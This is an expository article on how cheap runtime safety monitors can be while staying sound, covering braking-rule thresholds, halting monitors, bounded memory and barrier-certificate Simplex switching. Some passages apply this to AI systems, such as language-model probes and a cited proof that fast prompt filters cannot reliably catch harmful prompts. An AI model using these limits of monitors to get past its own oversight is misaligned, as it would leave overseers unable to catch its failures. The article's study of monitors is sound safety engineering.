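# How cheap a safety monitor can be while staying sound

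## What a safety monitor does and what makes it sound

A safety monitor watches another system while it runs and decides at each step whether to raise an alarm. Engineers add one when they cannot prove in advance that the system will behave well, for example because a human pilot or a large neural network makes its decisions. An alarm triggers a fallback, such as a backup controller taking over the aircraft, or a chatbot's operator replacing the answer with a refusal, switching to a weaker model or calling in a human reviewer. Monitors differ greatly in how much computation they need, how often they interrupt harmless behaviour and how many failures they miss. Improving one of these usually worsens another.

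### The parts of a monitored system

A monitored system has an untrusted part, a monitor, a fallback, and a set of states or outputs that its designers marked as unsafe. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes a student pilot who passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g while flying an F-16 over Arizona in May 2016. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System then rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The pilot is the untrusted part, and contact with the terrain is the unsafe state. The monitor projects the path a recovery would take and compares it with a terrain profile plus a buffer. The fallback is the roll and pull-up.

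That test does not depend on why the aircraft is diving. Hobbs and colleagues see this as the main attraction of the arrangement, because engineers who have verified the monitor and the fallback need not repeat that work when the untrusted controller changes or becomes more complicated.

An alarm that sounds only once the system is unsafe comes too late. A car two feet from a wall and heading for it at 100 miles an hour has not hit anything yet, but no brakes will stop it in time. The alarm has to sound while the system is still in the recoverable region, the set of states from which the fallback can keep the system safe indefinitely. This region depends on the fallback as well as the danger, so better brakes enlarge it. When the physics is more complicated, engineers can sometimes mark out part of the region with a barrier certificate, a function of the state whose sign separates safe from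 unsafe states and whose rate of change proves that the system cannot cross from safe to unsafe. Timing is easier with text, because an operator can withhold a chatbot's answer at any point before its release. The hard part is telling which answers are harmful.

### Misses, false alarms and soundness

A monitor misses a failure if it raises no alarm or raises one too late for the fallback to work. Recall is the share of failures that the monitor catches in time, and the miss rate is one minus recall. If a monitor catches 190 of 200 failures in time, its recall is 95% and its miss rate is 5%.

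An alarm is false if no failure would have occurred without the fallback. Nobody can observe this directly, because the fallback changes what happens, so the developers of the F-16 system needed a practical substitute. In a 1995 study, pilots dove toward the ground and started a recovery when the dive passed their comfort threshold. The developers used these flights to set a limit of 1.5 seconds. An automatic pull-up that starts with less than 1.5 seconds to spare is not a nuisance, because an alert pilot would already have acted.

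Many monitors compute a score and raise an alarm when it passes a threshold. A probe, for example, is a small classifier that computes its score from the internal activations a language model has already computed. Lowering the threshold can add alarms but never removes any, so it can reduce misses at the risk of more false alarms. The share of alarms that are false also depends on the base rate, which is the share of all cases that are failures. The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Hobbs and colleagues contrast the F-16, where a needless pull-up interrupts a mission, with a lift, whose passengers can take the stairs if the doors will not close.

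A monitor's conservatism is how much harmless behaviour it stops to guarantee that it stops harmful behaviour. One can measure it by how long the fallback is in control, or by the size of the region where the untrusted part may act freely.

A monitor is sound if it catches every failure that could occur under its stated assumptions. Catching every failure in a test of ten thousand cases does not prove that a monitor is sound, because the assumptions may allow failures that the test did not include. A sound monitor may raise any number of false alarms.

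"Sound" has more than one meaning in the literature. *Soundness and its Role in Bug Detection Systems*, by Xie, Naik and colleagues, defines soundness for bug-finding tools as the ability to detect all possible errors of a certain class, which matches the sense here. But the abstract of a 2016 talk at SPLASH, a software conference, says that a sound static analysis, which examines code without running it, catches all bugs, whereas a sound dynamic analysis, which watches the program run, warns only of real ones. In runtime verification, the field that turns logical formulas into monitors, soundness sometimes requires both yes and no verdicts to be correct. *On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics*, by Amara, Foughali and colleagues (2026), considers monitors that read a run event by event and may at some point output yes or no. Such a monitor is sound if a yes guarantees that every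 continuation of the run satisfies the property and a no guarantees that every continuation violates it. The paper treats catching every violation as a separate requirement, called violation completeness.

Under their definition, a monitor that never returns a verdict is sound, and one that rejects every run is unsound unless every run is a violation. The timing also differs, because the monitor can correctly reject a run only once every possible continuation is a violation, which is too late for a fallback to prevent it.

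### A braking car

Take a car that drives straight at a fixed obstacle. Its brakes slow it by 6 m/s², the monitor checks the gap every 0.1 seconds, and the car cannot speed up within a step. At speed v the car needs v²/(2 × 6), or v²/12, metres to stop once it brakes. If the monitor lets one more step go by, the car first covers up to 0.1v metres. The monitor therefore brakes when the gap falls to

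0.1v + v²/12.

This rule is sound because if the gap is larger than the threshold at one check, then at the next check it is still larger than v²/12, which is enough room to stop, and the speed has not risen. At that point, either the monitor brakes and the car stops short of the obstacle, or the gap is again above the threshold and the same reasoning covers the next step. The rule is also exact, because with any smaller threshold, a driver who held the speed for one more step could hit the obstacle. At 10 m/s (36 km/h), the monitor brakes at a gap of 1 + 8.3 = 9.3 m.

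The designer can also omit the speed sensor and the arithmetic. If the car's top speed is 30 m/s, the monitor can always use the threshold for that speed, braking whenever the gap is 3 + 75 = 78 m or less. This is also sound, because 78 m is at least as large as the exact threshold at every speed the car can reach.

| Speed | Exact rule brakes at | Fixed rule brakes at | Extra distance lost to the fixed rule |
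|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 2.6 m | 78 m | 75.4 m |
| 10 m/s | 9.3 m | 78 m | 68.7 m |
| 20 m/s | 35.3 m | 78 m | 42.7 m |
| 30 m/s | 78 m | 78 m | 0 m |

At 10 m/s, the fixed rule brakes 69 m, or nearly seven seconds, earlier than necessary on each approach. It also keeps a parked car's brakes on whenever anything stands within 78 m ahead, so the car could hardly ever pull out into a city street. A designer can choose an intermediate monitor that only distinguishes speeds up to 15 m/s from higher ones. This monitor can brake at 20.3 m in the lower band and at 78 m in the upper, which recovers 58 of the 69 m for a car at 10 m/s.

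A more general version of the exact rule appears in *Implicit Definitions with Differential Equations for KeYmaera X (System Description)* (2022), a paper on a theorem prover for systems that mix software and physics. It covers a robot that brakes at b, may accelerate at up to A during a step of length ε, and faces obstacles that approach at up to V. The robot may go on driving only if the distance exceeds

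v²/2b + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + ε(v + V)) + Vv/b.

With A = V = 0, b = 6 and ε = 0.1, this becomes the car's rule. If the car can accelerate at 3 m/s² within a step, the threshold at 10 m/s rises from 9.3 m to 9.9 m. If instead the obstacle is a person who may walk towards the car at 2 m/s, the threshold rises to 12.9 m.

### Cheapness needs a fixed conservatism

A monitor can be sound without computing anything, provided the fallback is safe from the system's starting state. It can raise the alarm at every step, so the untrusted part never acts and the monitor misses no failure. With such a monitor, a car would never leave the kerb and a chatbot would refuse every user.

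In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) describe a decision module that receives plans from unverified controllers and is "correct" if it accepts only plans that keep the system safe forever. A module that rejects every plan meets this definition, and they remark that "achieving only safety is trivial". They therefore add a second theorem, on transparency, which gives three conditions that together guarantee no false alarms, so the untrusted controller's own command runs at every step. The conditions are that every command from that controller leaves the system recoverable, the backup planner finds a safe plan whenever one exists, and the module accepts every safe plan.

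At the opposite extreme, a monitor that never raises the alarm also needs no sensors or computation and has no false alarms, but it misses every failure. Comparing the resources that two sound monitors need is therefore of little use without also comparing how much harmless behaviour each one stops. In the car, dropping the speed sensor gives up 69 m of road at 10 m/s, and whether that is acceptable depends on where the car drives. Xie and colleagues assess bug finders in a similar way, weighing missed bugs, computation and the time users lose on spurious warnings. They expect sound tools to be the better choice where soundness adds little overhead or where a single missed bug could be catastrophic.

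The most obvious burden of running a monitor is the computation each decision requires, which matters most on small machines. Hobbs and colleagues note that limits on size, weight and power, together with the need to survive vibration and radiation, can rule out fast onboard processors.

Worst-case delay needs separate consideration, because a monitor that usually finishes a check in a millisecond may occasionally take a second. In the braking rule, longer delays make the monitor more conservative. Every additional 0.1 seconds between checks adds 1 m to the threshold at 10 m/s and 3 m at 30 m/s. Mehmood and colleagues limit the time for each safety check. If a check does not finish within the limit, their module abandons it and follows a backup plan that it verified at an earlier step. Memory is therefore a third requirement, since the module must always store such a plan.

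Finally, a monitor takes one-off design work. Engineers can compute a safe region beforehand, which leaves little to do at run time, but for complex systems this may be intractable, and the region they find may be far smaller than the largest possible one. Alternatively, they can simulate the fallback afresh at each step, which takes more computation at run time. Design work also includes the proof. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) wrote that proofs about software had been expensive because they took specialised labour, and suggested that AI systems could take over much of it.

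### Three grades of assurance

Evidence that a monitor misses little or nothing can be a proof from a model, a statistical bound or a set of tests. A proof covers every behaviour the model allows. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), formal verification provides a 100% guarantee under specified assumptions, but the methods available then could not give strong assurance about how frontier AI systems behave.

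A statistical bound is an upper limit on the probability of failure, usually with a stated confidence. It suits complicated systems better, but *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop that Rajeev Alur organised, notes that it may miss rare events and that it relies on assumptions about the inputs that may not hold once the system is in use. Tests without such a bound show only how the monitor did on the cases tried.

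Dalrymple and colleagues divide the same range more finely, into levels from 0 to 10. Ad hoc testing is level 1. Level 9 requires a sound upper bound on the probability of failure (a proof that the probability is zero is a special case), and level 10 also requires that humans can read and check the proof. Monitors for language models tend to be at lower levels, because a proof needs a formal definition of failure and nobody has one for harmful advice. For most of these monitors, it makes more sense to report a measured miss rate than to claim soundness.

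### What a proof assumes

The proof that the car's rule is safe assumes the brakes manage 6 m/s², so it fails if a wet road reduces that to 4 m/s². At 10 m/s, the exact rule may then start to brake as late as 8.3 m from the obstacle, and the car hits it at 5.8 m/s. The fixed rule would still stop the car with more than 60 m to spare, so its conservatism gives some protection against a wrong model. At 30 m/s the fixed rule has no extra margin, and under either rule the car may hit the obstacle at 17 m/s.

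Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) note in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* that verification finds the bugs in a model or shows that there are none, but cannot show whether the model is realistic. Dalrymple and colleagues offer a way to account for this uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system proved safe for n steps should stay safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. At ten checks a second, an hour has 36,000 steps, so even a one-in-a-million chance of model error per step lowers the guarantee to about 96.5% for the hour.

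Soundness also depends on an assumption about sensor error. If the gap reading may be up to half a metre too long, adding half a metre to the threshold restores soundness. No margin protects against a sensor that freezes. The F-16 system checks the subsystems it depends on and does not start a recovery when one of them has failed, because a faulty navigation unit could make it roll the aircraft inverted and pull down into the ground. The system then can't protect the pilot until the fault clears.

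The proof also assumes that the fallback works, which requires that the brakes work and that standing still is safe. Mitsch and colleagues prove that some of their robots never collide while moving, but note that such a robot can still "go kamikaze and stop in unsafe places", where an oncoming vehicle has no room to avoid it. They also prove a stronger property, that the robot leaves the other party room to brake, but this requires knowing how well the other party brakes and how fast it reacts. For aircraft, which cannot stop in mid-air, Mehmood and colleagues suggest flying in non-intersecting circles until a human steps in.

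The last part is the specification, which states what counts as a failure. The car's specification covers the obstacle in front but not the traffic behind. Participants in the workshop behind *Science of Safe AI* worried that systems built around exaggerated worst cases could be overly cautious and therefore less safe, and the fixed rule shows how that could happen. Under this rule, the car brakes as hard as it can for an object 78 m away, even at 10 m/s. A lorry following closely may then hit the car from behind, which the specification doesn't count as a failure.

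## What a monitor with little memory or computing time can decide

The braking monitor needs only the current gap and speed, because how the car got there makes no difference to whether it can stop. Many other rules depend on the past. For example, a rule may let a program send messages only until it reads a private file, so the monitor must remember whether the program has read one. Limits on memory and on computing time between steps therefore restrict which rules a monitor can enforce exactly. A monitor with too little of either may still be sound, but only if it also stops some harmless runs.

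### Rules that a halting monitor can enforce

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) analyzes what a monitor can enforce if it observes the steps of a single run and can respond only by halting the system. The monitor has no information about other possible runs, so each run must satisfy or break the rule on its own. It also has no information about future steps. If the steps so far break the rule, the monitor cannot let the system continue on the chance that later steps will repair the breach, because the system might stop first. A breach must therefore be final. Since the monitor has to halt the system at some definite step, every run that breaks the rule must do so after finitely many steps. A halting monitor can enforce only rules that meet all these conditions. These rules are called safety properties and, informally, require that some bad thing never happens.

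Schneider's example of an enforceable rule is that a program sends no message after it has read a file. The monitor has two states, "no file read yet" and "file read", and halts the program if it tries to send a message in the "file read" state. The monitor needs one bit of memory, however long the program runs.

A monitor cannot enforce a rule that every customer who pays will eventually receive the service. However long the seller has delayed, the service could still come at the next step, so no delay proves that the seller has broken the rule. Halting the seller would only ensure that the customer gets nothing. The monitor can enforce a weaker rule, that a seller who has taken payment does nothing else before serving the customer, but a seller who stops working altogether still obeys it.

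Adding a deadline to a guarantee of service makes it a safety property, but a monitor that can only halt the system may still be unable to enforce it. For example, if nobody may wait for a resource longer than a set number of seconds, halting the system does not help, because the clock keeps running. Schneider points out that the limit is enforceable if it is measured in execution steps instead, since a halted system takes no more steps.

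A monitor that rules out more runs than it has to still enforces its safety property. The designer can therefore save memory by using a stricter rule, much as the fixed braking rule removes the need for a speed sensor. For example, a monitor that forbids all messages from the start enforces the file rule with no memory, but it also stops every program that sends messages without ever opening a file.

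Designers can sometimes save computing time without making the rule stricter. Examining every machine instruction takes a lot of computing time, but Schneider observes that a monitor can skip any step that would leave its state unchanged. In memory protection, for example, the processor's hardware lets ordinary memory accesses through and passes only exceptional ones to the monitor. The designer must then trust this filter too, because a program that could corrupt it would get past the monitor.

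### Remembering which events occurred but not their order

Monitoring some safety properties takes unlimited memory. Schneider's example is the rule that a variable must always equal the sum of all its earlier values, a sum that can grow without limit. He expected real security rules to need only modest storage.

Fong (2004), in *Access Control By Tracking Shallow Execution History*, studied monitors that record which events have occurred but not in what order or how often. With n kinds of event, this takes n bits however long the run is. That is enough to enforce the Chinese Wall policy, which keeps consultants from advising a client when they have inside knowledge of a competitor. A consultant who has opened one bank's files may keep reading them and open an oil company's, but may not open a rival bank's. The monitor needs only the set of files the consultant has already opened to decide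 whether to allow the next one.

Fong also proved that these monitors are strictly weaker than ones that remember the full history. For example, a rule might permit only the event sequences abcd and badc. After two events, the monitor has recorded that a and b occurred but not their order, so it cannot determine whether c or d should come next. If it permits both, it also lets through the forbidden sequence abdc, which is a miss. To be sound, it must either block one of the permitted sequences before its second event is complete or stop both after two events.

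*Execution Monitoring Enforcement Under Memory-Limitation Constraints* (Talhi, Tawbi and Debbabi, 2008) classifies the rules that monitors can enforce when they can store only a bounded history. *Bounded-Memory Runtime Enforcement* (2022) studies a monitor whose fallback is to delay events in a fixed-size buffer instead of halting the system. When the buffer is full, the monitor must choose which events to discard.

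### Counting to a deadline

Suppose a server must answer every request within 100 steps, and only one request is open at a time. The fallback is an error message, which counts as an answer and can be sent immediately. An exact monitor counts the steps since the request arrived and triggers the fallback at step 100. It needs one state for each count and one for when no request is open. That is about 100 states, which fit in 7 bits.

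A monitor with ten states that receives no help cannot count that far. While the server is silent, the monitor gets the same input at every step, so within ten steps it must either raise the alarm or return to an earlier state. If it returns to an earlier state, it repeats the same loop until the server answers, and if the server never answers, it never raises the alarm. To be sound, it must therefore raise the alarm by about step 10.

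An outside clock that ticks every 10 steps allows a much later alarm. The monitor now counts ticks. The first tick after a request comes 1 to 10 steps later, depending on when the request arrived, so the tenth tick comes between steps 91 and 100 and the eleventh between steps 101 and 110. Since the eleventh is always too late, the monitor must raise the alarm on the tenth, up to nine steps early. The same reasoning gives the figures for other clocks:

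| Clock ticks every | Alarm on tick | States | Memory | Earliest alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 100 | 101 | 7 bits | step 100 |
| 10 steps | 10 | 11 | 4 bits | step 91 |
| 25 steps | 4 | 5 | 3 bits | step 76 |
| 50 steps | 2 | 3 | 2 bits | step 51 |
| 100 steps | 1 | 2 | 1 bit | step 1 |

The number of false alarms depends on how close to the deadline the server usually answers. If every answer comes within 90 steps, the 4-bit monitor raises none. If 1% of answers come between steps 91 and 100, spread evenly, the alarm goes off before about half of those answers, so about one request in 200 causes a false alarm.

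The clock has to count to ten, so total memory falls only if many monitors share one clock. A server with 10,000 connections, each with its own monitor, would save 3 bits per connection. A monitor could avoid the early alarms by recording the clock's position between ticks when the request arrived, but storing one of ten positions along with the number of ticks would bring it back to about 100 states.

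### What another counter buys

Henzinger and Saraç (2021), in *Quantitative and Approximate Monitoring*, study this kind of exchange for monitors that estimate a number, such as the longest response time in a run. Their monitors use counters that can hold whole numbers of any size. One kind of request takes two counters, one for the current wait and one for the longest so far, so ten kinds take twenty. If no two requests are ever open at once, eleven are enough, because all ten kinds can share the counter for the current wait. If two requests do overlap, the monitor with eleven counters has to ignore one of them or forget a maximum.

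With only six counters, the designer can put the ten kinds into pairs and store one maximum for each pair. That maximum is correct for the slower kind but may be too high for the other. If one kind has a limit of 50 steps and its partner has a limit of 100, the monitor treats a permitted wait of 80 steps for the partner as a breach of the lower limit. The monitor remains sound because its estimates are never too low, but it raises false alarms.

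For some quantities, there is always something to gain from more memory. Henzinger and Saraç prove the following theorem:

*There is a quantity p, defined for every infinite run, such that for every k > 1 and every monitor with k counters that approximates p from below, some monitor with k + 1 counters also approximates p from below and is more precise. The same is true of approximation from above.*

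A monitor approximates p from below if its long-run estimates never exceed the true value. One such monitor is more precise than another if its estimate is at least as high on every run and higher on at least one.

In the proof, a run is a stream of numbers, and the rule is that at every point each number must have appeared at least as often as the next one up. The quantity p is the time at which the run first breaks this rule, or infinity if it never does. A monitor that approximates p from below never estimates a breach as later than it is, so it reports every breach, but it may also report one in a run that has none. The crudest version always outputs zero, so its alarm is always on. An additional counter can remove some of the errors by tracking one more pair of neighbouring numbers, but no finite number of counters removes them all. The theorem compares only the long-run estimates and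 does not guarantee that the monitor reports a breach in time for a fallback to act.

The proof builds on *A Theory of Register Monitors* (Ferrère, Henzinger and Saraç, 2018), which shows that for every k ≥ 1, some rule can be monitored with k + 1 counters but not with k. The number of counters matters because these monitors may carry out only a fixed number of instructions between one event and the next. Without a time limit, two counters are enough for any computation.

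Suppose orders pass through k + 1 stages, and at no point may more orders have reached a stage than have reached the one before it. The k differences between the counts of neighbouring stages determine which continuations are permitted, so the number of situations the monitor must tell apart after n events grows like nᵏ. In this model, the monitor can only increase a counter by one, copy one counter to another and test whether two counters are equal. Only the differences between counters affect what it does, and k counters have k − 1 independent differences, so the number of situations a monitor with k counters can tell apart grows only like nᵏ⁻¹. In a long enough run, it must treat two situations alike even though some continuation is permitted in one and forbidden in the other. It will then either miss a breach or raise a false alarm.

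More powerful instructions let a monitor check more properties. Ferrère and colleagues show that a monitor that can add needs only six registers to check every safety property that a computer can check. But in their construction, the calculation can fall behind the run, so the alarm may come too late.

Saraç (2025) proves in *A Monitoring-Oriented Theory and Classification of Quantitative Specifications* that finitely many states are enough to approximate some quantities to any desired precision. Roughly, these are quantities whose range of possible values narrows to a single value as the run goes on. One example is a score that equals 1 if a run never breaks a rule and 1 − 1/2ⁿ if it first breaks the rule at step n. After ten steps without a breach, the monitor can give the score to within a thousandth and stop. But this score gives almost no weight to late failures, so it would be a poor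 measure of safety when a failure at step 1,000 does as much harm as one at step 1.

### Tests that cannot be exact

Hybrid systems combine continuous change with switches between modes, as when a thermostat turns a heater on and off. Before a monitor lets such a system continue, it should establish that the system will still be in the recoverable region. However, Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025), in *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture*, note that whether a hybrid system can reach a given set of states is undecidable in general. This means that no program, however much memory and time it has, can answer the question correctly for every hybrid system and always finish.

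A sound test that always finishes must therefore raise some false alarms. Suppose the test answers either "safe" or "alarm". Because it is sound, it answers "safe" only if the system cannot reach an unsafe state. If it never raised a false alarm, it would answer "safe" in every such case, and so would solve the undecidable problem. It must raise false alarms in infinitely many cases, because a designer could correct a finite number with a list of exceptions. A time limit does not help, since an unfinished check must also trigger the fallback.

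This argument applies to a test that must work for all hybrid systems. A particular system may have an exact test, as the braking car does. We also can't infer from undecidability alone how often a general test will raise false alarms in practice.

What a monitor with little memory or computing time can decide depends largely on how its test approximates. Maderbacher and colleagues describe tools that use a chain of simple shapes to enclose every state a system could reach. If no shape touches an unsafe state, the system is safe for the period the shapes cover. If one does, the result is inconclusive, because the shapes may also include states the system can't reach.

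If a robot moves in a straight line from one corner of a square room to the opposite corner, the smallest box around its path with sides parallel to the walls is the whole room, so an obstacle anywhere in the room causes an alarm. Ten smaller boxes placed along the path cover only a tenth of the floor, but the tool must compute and check all ten. Over longer periods the errors accumulate, and the monitor switches to the fallback more often than it needs to. Maderbacher and colleagues try to reduce these unnecessary switches with further checks while the system runs.

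Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, for some language models, no prompt filter that runs much faster than the model can reliably tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. The proof assumes that there are cryptographic puzzles that nobody can solve without a set amount of computing time.

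## Switching rules derived from barrier certificates

A monitor can compute a set that contains every state the system could reach, but the set becomes less accurate the further ahead the monitor predicts. With a barrier certificate, engineers can prove long-run safety once, before the system goes into service, so the monitor has to check only one step ahead. In the best case, it evaluates a polynomial and compares the result with a fixed number.

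### The Simplex architecture

Most of these monitors belong to the Simplex architecture, a design from the 1990s that uses two controllers. The advanced controller, which may be a neural network, performs better but is untrusted because nobody has proved it safe. The baseline controller is the fallback and has a safety proof. The monitor, or decision module, checks the system's state at regular intervals, called control periods, and selects which controller's commands to carry out until the next check.

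The module must switch to the baseline controller if the advanced controller's command could make the system unsafe before the next check or leave it outside the recoverable region. Looking one control period ahead is fairly easy because little can change in that time. Proving that a state is recoverable is harder because nobody knows in advance how long the baseline controller will need to overcome the system's momentum, so the proof has to cover the indefinite future. In *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates* (2017), Yang, Islam and colleagues proposed using a barrier certificate to prove recoverability and a separate calculation to check the single control period.

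### What a barrier certificate proves

Write x for the state, u for the command and ẋ = f(x, u) for the law of motion. In the form that Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, use, a barrier certificate is a function h that satisfies these inequalities:

- h(x) < 0 for every unsafe state x
- h(x) ≥ 0 for every other state x
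- ḣ(x) + σ(h(x)) ≥ 0 for every state x, when the baseline controller chooses u

Here ḣ is the time derivative of h, which follows from f by the chain rule, and σ is an increasing function with σ(0) = 0. The simplest choice is σ(h) = h, which turns the last inequality into ḣ ≥ −h. Under the baseline controller, h may then fall, but the limit on how fast it can fall shrinks as it approaches zero. If h starts at a positive value h₀, it is at least h₀e⁻ᵗ after t seconds, so it never reaches zero and the system stays safe.

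Suppose a point moves along a line with ẋ = u and is safe while it stays between −1 and 1. The baseline controller steers it towards the middle with u = −x. Let h = 1 − x². Then ḣ = −2xu = 2x², and ḣ + h = 1 + x², which is positive everywhere. The baseline controller can therefore take over at any position strictly between −1 and 1.

As written, the inequalities don't allow for states that are not yet unsafe but can no longer be kept from becoming so. Engineers must either count these states as unsafe or use the looser conditions of Yang and colleagues, under which the certificate separates the starting states from the unsafe ones and may have either sign elsewhere. In both cases, the monitor treats only states with h > 0 as recoverable. The true recoverable region may be larger, and any states in it that the certificate excludes can cause false alarms, however accurately the monitor predicts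 the next step.

### Finding a certificate before deployment

Checking the inequalities for the point on the line takes a minute, but finding a function that satisfies them for a realistic machine is much harder. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (Adhikary and Dey, 2026) describes the search as NP-hard, which means roughly that no known method is fast on every large case.

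Sum-of-squares optimisation makes the search more manageable by replacing the inequalities with a slightly stronger condition, that the expressions in them are sums of squares. A polynomial that is a sum of squares cannot be negative anywhere. For instance, the expression 1 + x² above equals 1² + x², so we know it is never negative without checking any values of x. The engineer chooses the degree of h, and a solver looks for coefficients that meet the condition. This problem is convex once the engineer has fixed some of the unknowns, and efficient methods exist for convex problems. The method needs polynomial equations of motion, and it can fail even when a certificate exists, because some polynomials that are never negative are not sums of squares.

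Damare and colleagues begin with a Lyapunov function, whose value falls steadily as the baseline controller brings the system to rest. They take the largest region within the safety limits that one of the function's level curves encloses, then use the solver to expand it into other shapes. The expansion takes more work in advance but reduces false alarms, because it gives the advanced controller a larger region to operate in.

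The solver works with rounded numbers and sometimes returns a wrong answer, which would invalidate the safety proof. Yang and colleagues therefore check each certificate with Z3, a solver for logical formulas, which looks for a state that breaks one of the inequalities. If Z3 finds one, they search for a certificate again with other settings.

A neural network can also serve as the candidate. Damare and colleagues implemented SyntheBC, which trains a network with two hidden layers on sampled states. Because the network is made of linear pieces, an optimisation program can check the inequalities over all states, and any counterexample goes back into the training. However, they used the polynomial method for their experiments. Their switching rule also suits polynomials better because it relies on derivatives of h, which the network lacks wherever two pieces meet.

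Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for NN-controlled Systems with Neural Barrier Certificate Guidance*, alternate between training a neural controller and verifying a neural barrier certificate for it, until they can prove that the controller itself is safe. The controller then needs no fallback, but engineers have to repeat the verification whenever they retrain it, a step that a Simplex design avoids.

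The computation required grows quickly with the number of state variables. A polynomial of degree four has up to 70 terms in four variables and up to 1,001 in ten. Yang and colleagues cite an industrial system with ten state variables to show that the method can handle large systems.

### Computing the reachable states at every step

At each check, the decision module of Yang and colleagues reads the state and the advanced controller's command. It computes all the states the system could pass through during the next control period and all its possible states at the end. The advanced controller keeps control only if none of these states is unsafe and all the final ones are recoverable according to the certificate.

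This is sound for the same reason as the braking rule. If the system starts in a recoverable state, it is also in one at every later check up to the switch.

Limiting reachability calculations to one period is a large improvement over earlier designs, which also used them to establish which states were recoverable. But the module must still finish the calculations within each period, and the number of regions to explore tends to grow exponentially with the number of state variables. Yang and colleagues suggest dividing the possible states and commands into cells beforehand and storing the reachable states for each cell in a table. This saves computing time but makes the monitor more conservative, because each entry must cover the worst state in its cell.

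### Predicting the certificate's value

Damare and colleagues use a decision module that predicts a single number, the value of h one control period ahead, and subtracts the largest possible prediction error. This avoids computing reachable states.

Let η be the length of the control period and suppose the command u stays constant during it. A Taylor expansion of degree n gives the prediction

ĥ(x, u) = h(x) + ḣη + ḧη²/2 + … + h⁽ⁿ⁾ηⁿ/n!,

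where h⁽ⁿ⁾ is the nth derivative of h over time. The module can calculate all these derivatives from the current state, the command and the law of motion. It doesn't need to know how the advanced controller chose the command.

By Taylor's theorem, the error in this prediction equals h⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾ηⁿ⁺¹/(n + 1)!, with the derivative taken at some unknown moment during the period. Since the moment is unknown, the engineer uses the largest size that the derivative can have in any admissible state:

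λ(u) = max |h⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾(x, u)| ηⁿ⁺¹/(n + 1)!.

The admissible states form a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each state variable. The error bound is valid only if the system stays inside the box for the whole period. To guarantee this, the engineer finds the fastest rate at which each variable can rise or fall anywhere in the box under the command u, multiplies it by η, and moves that variable's limits inwards by the result. A system that starts the period in the shrunken box cannot leave the full box before the next check.

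The resulting switching condition is:

*Switch to the baseline controller if ĥ(x, u) − λ(u) ≤ 0, or if x lies outside the shrunken box.*

To see why this is sound, suppose that h is positive at one check and the module does not switch. The state must be in the shrunken box, so it remains admissible during the period and λ(u) bounds the error. The true value of h at the next check is then at least ĥ(x, u) − λ(u), which is positive, so the state is still recoverable. The same reasoning applies at every later check, so h is still positive whenever the module does switch, and the baseline controller takes over in time.

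The engineer can derive formulas for h, the error bound and the shrunken box in advance. At run time the module only evaluates polynomials and makes comparisons, which Damare and colleagues expect to take far less computation than finding reachable states. Their 2022 paper gives no running times for the two methods on the same system.

### Three rules for a point on a line

For the point with ẋ = u and h = 1 − x², suppose the module checks every 0.1 seconds and that commands and admissible states both range from −1 to 1. The advanced controller proposes u = 1, which would move the point 0.1 to the right by the next check.

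The crudest rule uses only a bound on how fast h can change. Since ḣ = −2xu has magnitude at most 2, h can fall by at most 0.2 in one period. The module switches if h ≤ 0.2, which happens when |x| is at least 0.894. It therefore switches at x = −0.9, even though the point is moving towards the middle.

A first-order prediction, which accounts for the direction of motion, gives ĥ = 1 − x² − 0.2x. The second derivative of h is −2, so the error bound is 2 × 0.1²/2 = 0.01. The shrunken box runs from −1 to 0.9 because the point can only move right under this command. At x = −0.9, the prediction minus the error bound is 0.19 + 0.18 − 0.01 = 0.36, so the module keeps the advanced controller. At x = 0.9, it is 0.19 − 0.18 − 0.01 = 0, so the module switches.

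| Position | h now | Crude rule: h − 0.2 | First-order rule: ĥ − 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.95 | 0.098 | −0.103, switch | 0.278, stay |
| −0.9 | 0.190 | −0.010, switch | 0.360, stay |
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.800, stay | 0.990, stay |
| 0.895 | 0.199 | −0.001, switch | 0.010, stay |
| 0.9 | 0.190 | −0.010, switch | 0.000, switch |

Computing the reachable states exactly would lead to the same decisions as the first-order rule, because a point starting at 0.9 reaches 1, where h is zero. On the right, the crude rule switches only 0.006 too early. Nearly all its false alarms occur on the left, where the point is moving away from danger. Avoiding them takes one more multiplication and one more addition per check.

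The first-order rule is exact here because the second derivative of h is the same everywhere. Usually it varies, and the engineer must use its largest value in the box. With h = 1 − x⁴, which is also a valid certificate for this baseline controller, the first-order rule switches at 0.898 if the box runs from −1 to 1, and at 0.848 if it runs from −2 to 2. The wider box contains states the point never reaches, but their larger second derivatives still increase the error bound.

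Wintz and Sanfelice, in *Forward Invariance-Based Hybrid Control Using Uncertified Controllers*, criticise the rule for this reason. They consider it excessively conservative to use the extreme values over the entire admissible set, and they object that the set has to be a box. Their supervisor uses only the current value of the barrier function and its current rate of change under the advanced controller. In terms of h, it switches when h is below a threshold and the advanced controller isn't raising it fast enough. This rule would also keep the advanced controller running at x = −0.9.

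However, their proof assumes that the supervisor checks continuously. Suppose it switches once h falls to 0.1 but checks only every 0.1 seconds. At x = 0.94, h is still 0.116, so the supervisor does not switch, and by the next check x has reached 1.04. If the supervisor checks at intervals, the designer must raise the threshold, and calculating the increase again requires a bound on how far the system can move between checks.

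### Between two checks

The soundness argument above shows that h is positive at every check. With a first-order prediction, the system also stays safe between checks. The lower bound on h during the period is a concave curve from h(x) to ĥ − λ. A concave curve never falls below the lower of its two ends, and both ends are positive.

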